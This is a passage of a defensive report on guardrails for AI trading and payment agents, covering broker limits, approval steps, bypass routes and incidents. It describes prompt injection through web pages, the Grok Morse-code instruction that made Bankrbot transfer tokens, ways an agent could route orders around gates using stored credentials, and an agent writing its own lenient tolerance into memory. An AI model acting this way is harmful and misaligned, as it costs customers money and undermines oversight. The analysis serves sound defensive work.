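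Robinhood's main protection is a separate account. According to the company's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can trade only in that account. A customer who puts $2,000 into it sets a limit that the agent can't override. The mistaken order for 400 shares of X would fail for lack of money, since Robinhood doesn't offer margin borrowing in these accounts, according to the survey. But the limit applies to the whole account, so a customer who deposits $10,000 for several strategies gets no separate limit for each one.

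The separate account doesn't protect privacy, because the agent can read the account numbers, positions, balances and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An instruction hidden in a web page might therefore get the agent to reveal information about accounts it can't trade in.

The strength of Robinhood's approval step depends on whether the app or the agent enforces it. An approval in the Robinhood app would be much harder for a misled agent to bypass than its own commitment to ask first. Robinhood's support page warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent*, written when agents could buy only stocks, lists one tool for reviewing an order and another for placing it. If using the review tool first is left to the agent, it could skip the review. The product page now describes approvals that are on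 by default, but it doesn't specify whether they apply to outside agents as well as Robinhood's own.

Wang and Saxena also found that Robinhood's documents were inconsistent about options. According to a support article, agents could only buy options, but the order tool also allowed covered calls, cash-secured puts, and spreads. They scored the order tool, which is sensible because the agent uses it. But if Robinhood enforces the narrower rule, the worst loss would be the premium.

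Much of the difference between brokers comes from existing rules about customers. Under FINRA Rule 2360, a broker considers each customer's experience and finances before approving them for particular kinds of options trading. At most of these brokers, the agent inherits that approval, although the customer's experience is not evidence about the software. Wang and Saxena recommend giving the agent its own approval level. Excluding uncovered options from that level would remove the risk of unlimited loss from all six interfaces that have it, without any change to the agents.

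### Who bears the losses

Under brokers' terms, customers bear trading losses. tastytrade's server disclosures make customers responsible for all orders from their accounts, "including any automated or unattended trading". Robinhood tells customers, "You assume all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", and adds that it doesn't supervise, monitor or audit outside agents.

Finder, a personal finance site, compared the published terms of Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull and found that all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer. Coinbase Advisor does so even though it is a registered investment adviser with a legal duty to act in its clients' interests. Coinbase's product for outside agents gives customers more control than some of the others. It has a separate account and lets the customer limit how much money the agent can use, which assets it can trade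 and how large each trade can be. Webull connects the agent to the customer's main account, and its disclosures don't describe a separate one.

The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 of a customer's missing assets, including up to $250,000 in cash, when a US brokerage fails. It doesn't cover bad or unintended trades at a solvent broker.

When it launched agent trading in May, Robinhood (2026) said that its support staff could compare a customer's request with what the agent did and help resolve disputes. The comparison could help a customer prove that the agent made a mistake, but Robinhood doesn't promise in its terms to refund the loss.

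These terms also don't settle every legal question. For example, a contract with a customer doesn't release a broker from the market access rule. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about AI trading agents. According to Finder, a letter that month included questions about who is accountable for an agent's decisions and whether a broker's duties still apply when a customer's own agent places the trade. Finder had found no public reply when it published its comparison.

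The terms probably weaken brokers' financial reasons for adding stronger limits, since the customer pays for most mistakes. Brokers still have some reason to limit losses, because a customer who owes more than the account holds may not be able to pay.

### Academic designs and many agents at once

Published research designs have similar gaps. In an earlier survey, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) used a framework called FARSIGHT to score 15 academic designs for trading agents, mostly for stocks. Two experts judged how well each design would anticipate a market crash, react to it, contain the losses and recover. They also judged its defences against false information, attacks on the agent, and harm to the market from a compromised agent.

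Twelve of the 15 designs got no credit on at least one of the four crash measures. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model. None of the designs required the agent both to verify where a piece of news came from and to confirm it elsewhere before acting on it.

Seven of the 15 had public code, and none of that code enforced a position limit or a stop-loss (an automatic sale once a loss reaches a set level) outside the model. The lack of limits is less dangerous because none of the code could send an order to a broker, but other developers could copy a design and connect it to a real account. The most widely used design has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub.

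Four of the seven code releases also lacked a component that their own paper or documentation described, and in one case it was the agent that manages risk. When Wang and Saxena rated the seven designs again from their code, only 39 of 63 ratings matched those they had given the papers, and the code was sometimes better and sometimes worse. These mismatches are a good reason to be cautious about the options survey. It examined code where it was public, but Interactive Brokers and TradeStation don't publish theirs, so their scores depend on what the companies wrote.

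The FARSIGHT results also show a problem with using language models as reviewers, because a model's separate assessment disagreed with the experts on 53% of the individual judgements. In the options survey, a language model helped with the scoring instead of rating separately, and a quotation supports every score. The error rate there may therefore be much lower, but nobody has measured it.

Wang and Saxena separately tested how much harm the missing controls could do when many agents trade together, because ratings alone can't show this. They gave three recent models a stock position and a fake headline, and all three sold everything. The models did the same when they read the false press release that cut the value of Emulex, a US technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000.

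Next, they put hundreds of simulated agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Even without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell made a crash the size of the 2010 one deeper, increasing the drop from 9.2% to 17.3%. The pause that US exchanges use to interrupt sudden price moves didn't start in any of the 300 headline runs. An automatic halt that didn't wait for the model, and hard loss limits set outside the model, removed both effects.

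The simulated crash depends on the agents acting alike at nearly the same time. Each sold its whole position in a single order, and all the orders arrived within one decision cycle. Agents with different models, news feeds and schedules would spread out their sales. Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 agent trading accounts by September 2026, so 400 agents is not unrealistic, but the simulation can't show how many of those agents would hold the same stock or believe the same story. The simulation is better evidence that halts and limits help when agents act together than that such a crash is likely.

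### Orders that never reach the check

Even a correctly coded limit can't stop an order that bypasses it. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) measured this problem for general-purpose agents. They listed 15 routes by which an agent can affect the outside world, such as calling a tool, opening its own network connection, or starting a program that keeps running after the tool call ends. They also listed eight arrangements of checks, from none to checks in the operating system's kernel, the core program that controls files, programs and network connections.

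For each arrangement, they replayed 15 fixed actions covering four of the routes. They compared the check's log with a separate kernel record and classified each action as checked, bypassed or prevented. An action counted as checked if the check evaluated it, even if its decision was wrong. No language model took part, so the results show which actions the checks cover but not how often an agent would try to avoid the checks.

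One arrangement combined the agent software's own permission system with a gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and its tools. This combination checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and connecting directly to the network. A control in the kernel checked seven of the 15 actions but missed all the tool calls. From their wider analysis, Toyoda and colleagues conclude that five of the 15 routes avoid every check outside the kernel, so adding more such checks would not cover them.

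This could matter for tastytrade's server, because the customer runs it on their own computer and gives it the account credentials. Some agents that connect to it, such as Claude Code, can also run commands. If such an agent could read the credentials, it could send an order directly to tastytrade and bypass both the dry-run token and the $50,000 limit. tastytrade's *Agent Quickstart* shows agents how to send orders this way in the test environment. It says that trading with real money "requires explicit human approval", but this safeguard depends on the agent following the instruction.

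Alpaca's ban on uncovered options doesn't have this weakness, because the brokerage applies it to every order, however it arrives. Limits at the broker are therefore safer than the same limits on the customer's computer. For limits that the broker doesn't offer, the developer's own gate should hold the credentials, and the developer can also block the agent's other network connections. In the guardscope tests, a network filter blocked both direct connections that the gateway alone had missed.

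Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues sent an action that the policy should refuse, and they continued only if the check refused it and recorded the refusal. Developers of trading agents could do the same in a test account, sending one forbidden order for each order type and each route to the broker. An oversized option order would probably have revealed that Webull's limits weren't in use.

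## Records from agents in use

Some of a trading agent's failures appear only after it has run for weeks, so developers cannot find them all by reading its code and sending it forbidden test orders. *AllPath*, an October 2026 paper by Tian Zhang and Meng Li, describes an agent that was used for seven and a half weeks. The agent traded in a paper account, which has real market prices but simulated money. A second account copied the operator's real holdings into a local record and never sent orders, so the operator placed any approved trades by hand. Much of the evidence concerns the decisions of the operator, who is also the paper's first author.

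### Which check covers which action

AllPath sends each kind of action to code, to the operator, or to both. Code decides anything that depends on arithmetic or comparing files, such as whether an order exceeds a cap. The operator decides questions of judgement, such as whether a stop-loss is too close to the current price.

| Action | Check before it takes effect |
|---|---|
| Share order that needs confirmation | Code, then the operator |
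| Share order from an automatic rule | Code |
| Purchase of an option | Code |
| Sale of an option the account holds | Code, with no cap on value |
| Strategy change proposed in chat | Code, then the operator |
| Strategy change proposed by the nightly review | Code, then the operator until 27 August; code alone after that |
| Starting or pausing a strategy | The operator, in two steps |
| Order caps, choice of models, account keys | The operator |

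Option orders never go to the operator, even though options are usually riskier than shares. AllPath only buys options, so each one can lose no more than its premium, and the gate caps both that premium and the total amount the account has in options.

The gate does not cap the value of orders that close an option position, because a cap could prevent the account from selling. With a $2,000 cap, for example, the agent could buy an option for $1,500 but could not sell it once it rose to $6,000, and the account would have to hold it even if its price then fell. The exemption is safer here than it would be for put spreads, because AllPath has no sold options that closing a position could leave uncovered. A daily limit on the number of trades still applies to closing orders, so earlier trades that day could apparently block a sale.

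A language model, Claude Opus 5, does a nightly review of the day's trading after the market closes. Code gives it a briefing with the actual fill prices, changes in positions and the full text of every strategy. Each strategy is a file with the reasons for holding a stock and the rules for trading it. The model can look up more information in up to 12 rounds of tool use, and then it writes a report. It has no tools for placing orders or approving anything. It can affect future trading only by adding notes to the agent's memory or proposing changes to a strategy.

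Code runs three integrity checks on each proposal, none of which tests whether the change is a good idea. The strategy file must be identical to the one the proposal started from, so that the proposal can't overwrite a newer change. The version number must go up. The proposal may change only the reasons and the rules, not whether the strategy is active or whether its orders need approval. The review can therefore tighten a stop-loss but can't authorize trades.

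### Strategy changes with and without approval

From 11 to 27 August, every change that the nightly review proposed needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four of the six proposed changes and vetoed two. The median decision took 8.8 hours. The fastest took 11 minutes, and the slowest, over a weekend, took 80.7 hours.

One approved change fixed a mistake in units. A strategy for Nvidia shares gave its target weight as a fraction, 0.2 for 20% of the account, but wrote its buying limits as percentages. One rule allowed purchases while the weight was below 12. Since a weight of 100% is 1 on the fractional scale, the limit could never block a purchase, and code would have enforced the rule as written. This is the same kind of error as a compliance rule that compiles but has the wrong meaning. A language model found the mismatch by reviewing the whole strategy, before it caused any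 reported harm.

Both vetoed proposals came after a stock had risen above the strategy's buying prices, and the review proposed buying near the current price instead. The operator refused, expecting chip stocks to move in cycles and become cheaper again. Both proposals had passed the integrity checks, and no further rule about file formats or order sizes would have stopped them. *AllPath* doesn't report the account's returns, so it is unknown whether the vetoes helped. The operator wrote down the reason for them only in September, at least two weeks after the decisions.

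From the evening of 27 August to 2 October, 56 changes from the nightly review took effect without approval, each within about two minutes. The integrity checks rejected none. A circuit breaker would have restored the approval step if the account had fallen too far from its peak, but it never tripped. The changes didn't consistently make the strategies more or less cautious. Four moved a stop-loss or another selling price closer to the market, and five moved one further away.

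The review added 19 new rules in this period. The operator later removed 11 of them, a median of 8 days after they took effect. The share of bad changes may be lower than 11 in 19, because 4 of the removals undid a single idea, an exit rule for options that the review had added to four strategies on the same night. The operator may also have removed some rules while reorganising a strategy rather than because they were wrong.

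The removals are better evidence that the operator kept reviewing changes after the approval step was gone, but about a week after the changes were made. That delay did little harm in a paper account. With real money, an automated strategy with a bad rule could place several orders in a week, and removing the rule wouldn't reverse them.

Changes that came through the chat agent still needed approval in the second period. The operator approved 53 of 57 and rejected one, and newer proposals replaced the other three. The high approval rate is not very informative, because the operator was usually part of the conversation that produced the proposal. The two periods also had different markets, and the first had only six proposals, so *AllPath* doesn't claim that either arrangement is safer.

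There is even less evidence about approving orders. Only 12 share orders went through the approval queue, and the operator approved 11. Automatic rules placed all the others. The orders may have been good, or the operator may have approved them too easily.

Approval through the queue took roughly 20 minutes to two hours, according to a note the agent wrote in its memory, and the price could move past the trigger in that time. On 21 September, a rule to sell shares in the chipmaker Micron above $1,050 led to a sale at $1,038. A limit price would have prevented the sale at the lower price, but the shares might then have gone unsold.

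In its note, the agent also advises treating each trigger as a zone extending about 1% on either side, and not counting a fill inside that zone as a fault in the rule. That may be reasonable, but the agent set this tolerance itself. Memory notes pass through a filter for injected instructions but don't need the operator's approval, so a note like this can change how later reviews judge the agent's trades.

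AllPath's approval screen compares the trigger price with the current one, which helps when approval is delayed. In the project's demonstration data, a rule to buy AMD below $155 fires at $154.62, but AMD has reached $164.15 by the time the operator opens the request. The operator would not see this 6.2% rise on a ticket that showed only "buy $2,000 of AMD".

### Failures that passed every gate

*AllPath* lists 20 defects and incidents. An independent reviewer assigned to attack each change before release found 13 of them, including a flaw that could have executed the same order twice. Six more appeared only in operation, and the last entry is a design decision. The three incidents most useful to other developers passed every gate, and the operator discovered them by hand.

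In the first case, all four strategies in use were marked "draft" for several days. The scheduler monitors only active strategies, so their stop-losses weren't working, but every screen displayed them as normal. A policy gate can't catch this, because it checks orders and these stop-losses would never send one. AllPath now labels such strategies "not monitored" and shows when the scheduler last ran. A stricter remedy would be a daily check in code that every holding for which the customer requested a stop-loss has a working one.

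In the second, AllPath displayed an order's submission time as its fill time. The agent submitted the order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market closed, and it filled at 09:34 on Tuesday. For 17 hours, the operator thought the trade had already happened. Someone in that position might sell shares they don't yet own or leave an unwanted order in place because it seems too late to cancel. The first fix was incomplete, and AllPath now keeps separate columns for the two times.

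In the third incident, the broker replied to option orders sent while the market was closed. Its replies had the web status code for success but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although they didn't exist. Each rule fires only once, so this left five rules inactive. The operator noticed the problem while reading the trading journal. AllPath now treats a reply with no order number as an error.

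That fix prevents the false record, but the software also has to look up the order before it reactivates the rule, or it may send a duplicate:

```
after sending an order:
    if the reply has an order number:
        record "accepted"
    otherwise:
        record "unknown" and keep the rule locked
        look up the order at the broker by its own identifier

when the broker reports a fill:
    record "filled", with the broker's time, price and quantity

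every few minutes:
    compare positions and open orders with the broker's records
    if they differ: stop opening positions and alert a person
```

An output filter that looks for private data or improper promises would have passed all three reports, because they were well formed and nothing in their wording was suspicious. Catching them requires comparing each claim with the broker's records. Code can also write the factual parts of a report directly from those records, leaving only the commentary to the model. AllPath does this for the briefing at the start of the nightly review, but a briefing built on a false journal entry would repeat the error.

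Another incident shows that exempting closing orders from caps does not ensure that an agent can close a position. A program that AllPath needed for option orders went missing for two and a half hours. The agent had already sold its shares in a combined position, but it failed 18 times to close the option before succeeding. The gate would have allowed the closing order at any time, but the agent had no way to send it. A person would have needed an alert and another route to the broker.

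### Ryt AI and confirmation by customers

AllPath's only operator understood the system well. Ryt AI, an assistant that makes payments but doesn't trade, shows how approval works with ordinary customers. *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes its use at Ryt Bank in Malaysia, where the assistant had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month.

A customer types a request such as "Transfer RM10 to Mike" (about $2). A guardrail model first screens it for fraud, privacy violations, attempts to reveal the system's instructions and other forbidden content. A second model, the intent classifier, classifies the request as a payment, an account question or something else. This model only routes the request and never compares the finished payment with it, so it is not an intent check.

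For a payment, an action agent extracts the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference. A validator checks these fields, and the agent asks the customer about anything missing. The bank's own systems then check the balance, the transaction limits and signs of money laundering. Finally, the customer sees a summary and can approve, edit or decline the payment.

Malaysian rules also require a second form of authentication, such as a password or fingerprint, when a transfer to a person or the day's total exceeds RM250. For payments to merchants, the limit applies only to each payment. As is usual for a cap with no running total, splitting a large payment into smaller ones avoids it. Ten payments of RM200 to a merchant would need ten confirmations but no second form of authentication.

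The guardrail model, the classifier and the action agents all run on ILMU, the bank's own language model, with a small add-on for each task. Because they share a model, their mistakes may overlap. The customer's confirmation and the limits built into the bank's systems don't depend on ILMU, so they probably add more protection than another ILMU-based check would.

The customer may still confirm a fraudulent payment. Ryt AI can read payment details from a photo of a bill, and a separate check screens images for content such as nudity. If a fraudster has changed the account number on the bill, the image contains nothing forbidden and the number may be valid. The customer may then compare the summary with the altered bill and find that they match.

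Chua and colleagues tested the assistant on 2,000 conversations, which a language model drafted and experts corrected. They compared ILMU with four models from OpenAI and Google on accuracy, speed, cost, compliance and language. They reported all the results as scores rescaled from 0 to 1, which don't show how many payments had the wrong amount or recipient. They also didn't test the assistant with any of its checks removed.

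In the bank's logs, fewer than 1.5% of cases contained hallucinations (false statements by the model), mostly in answers to general questions. The bank tolerates a rate of up to 0.5% for payments and similar tasks. At 80,000 transactions a month, that would be up to 400 errors a month before customers confirm. Chua and colleagues report that errors in payments are rare and don't affect execution, but they don't say how many payments customers edited or declined. That number would be the most direct evidence of the errors that confirmation catches, although some customers edit a payment because they have changed their minds.

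Confirmation is probably also more effective for payments than for trades. A customer knows the person they're paying and how much they owe, but an order ticket doesn't show whether the agent has a good reason to trade.

### Lobstar Wilde's mistaken transfer

On 22 February 2026, an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency instead of about $300 worth. Its maker, Nik Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, explained what happened in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. He had given the agent a wallet with $50,000, trading tools and an X account. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet.

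The agent repeatedly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of the token for people who asked it for money. Then its session crashed because the name of a tool call was longer than the model provider allowed. OpenClaw, the software running the agent, normally has the model save important facts before shortening a long conversation. The crash prevented this, and Pash had to start a new session.

In the new session, the agent read its old logs and resumed the habit, but it had no note of the tokens it already held. A man asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in cryptocurrency, to treat his uncle's tetanus. The agent bought about $300 worth of its token and only then checked its balance. It found 52 million tokens, mistook all of them for the new purchase, and sent them to him.

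Estimates of the loss vary widely. Pash values the tokens at about $450,000, while Finder puts them at about $250,000, based on the agent's own account. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the recipient sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. Selling so much of a small token at once pushes its price down, so the holding could not have been sold for its quoted value. Pash estimates that the agent sent about 1,500 times the intended amount.

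The transfer and the sale are public on the blockchain. The explanation comes from Pash, who could read the agent's logs. He first suspected an attack, then concluded the transfer was a mistake. His account fits the facts, since the stranger asked for only 4 SOL and nothing in the reported request explains why he received 52 million tokens. Pash doesn't know why the tool name was so long.

The crash was only part of the cause. An agent with no memory could have sent the right amount by checking its balance before and after the purchase, or by reading the quantity from the purchase record. Ryt AI also discards each conversation when the session ends, but the bank's systems keep the balance and check it before every payment. However good an agent's memory is, it should get facts about the account from the account itself.

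Neither an input screen nor a format check would have caught the error, because the request contained no injected command and the transfer was correctly formatted. An intent check could have caught it by converting the tokens to dollars and comparing the total with the planned gift. A $500 cap on each transfer would have blocked the transfer under any of the three valuations while still allowing the usual gifts. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) makes a similar point, that a cap or a restriction on recipients can be checked without establishing anyone's intent.

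Finder argues that brokers' protections wouldn't have stopped the transfer, because the agent wasn't their customer and the mistake took only seconds. A cap in the wallet's software would have stopped the transfer before it went out, without anyone having to react. SolanaFloor reports that Pash had deliberately concentrated on the agent's personality and motives rather than on guardrails. The agent was making one of its usual small gifts but used a wrong number, and a cap handles that kind of error well.

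### Transfers from Bankr wallets

Bankr lets people trade cryptocurrency by chatting with an agent called Bankrbot. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes an attacker who took about $150,000 by going through Grok, xAI's chatbot. The attacker first sent Grok's wallet a Bankr membership token, which gave Grok more permissions, and then asked Grok to decode a Morse code message that contained a transfer instruction. Grok passed the instruction on to Bankrbot, which sent the attacker three billion DRB tokens.

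A filter that looks for typical injection phrases would probably have missed the Morse code. By the time the instruction reached Bankrbot, it was a plain request from an account with permission to make it. The transfer matched Grok's request, so an intent check would have helped only if it had traced that request back to the person entitled to spend the money.

The membership token was a separate weakness because an outsider could expand an agent's permissions by sending it a gift. AllPath's rule against changing its own authorisation wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the change came from someone else. Only the wallet's owner should be able to expand permissions, through a channel that neither the agent nor an outsider controls.

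A policy gate could have stopped the transfer without decoding anything. Bankr's *Protecting Your Account* lists default limits of $500 per transaction and $500 in any 24-hour period. Moving $150,000 would take 300 days under the daily limit. Owners can also restrict transfers to approved recipients, though this is off by default. Bankr doesn't state when it introduced these controls, so they may not have existed at the time of the transfer. The limits would also fail if the membership token could raise them.

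In May 2026, a separate breach reportedly affected 14 Bankr wallets. The Grok incident doesn't show how this breach happened, and which check could have stopped it depends on the attacker's route. If the attacker sent requests through Bankr's agent or with a stolen access key, the default limits would have capped the total loss at $7,000 in any 24 hours. If the attacker had the wallets' private keys, they could have signed transfers without using Bankr, bypassing every screen, judge and gate in its software. Limits would then have to be built into the wallet itself, as in Ghosh's tests.

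The security company Blockaid had built checks on transactions and tokens into Bankr before the May breach. Such checks can warn users about fraudulent tokens, but a transfer of genuine tokens to a thief's address may look like any other payment. If owners suspect that a key has been stolen, Bankr tells them to pause the wallet before revoking the key.
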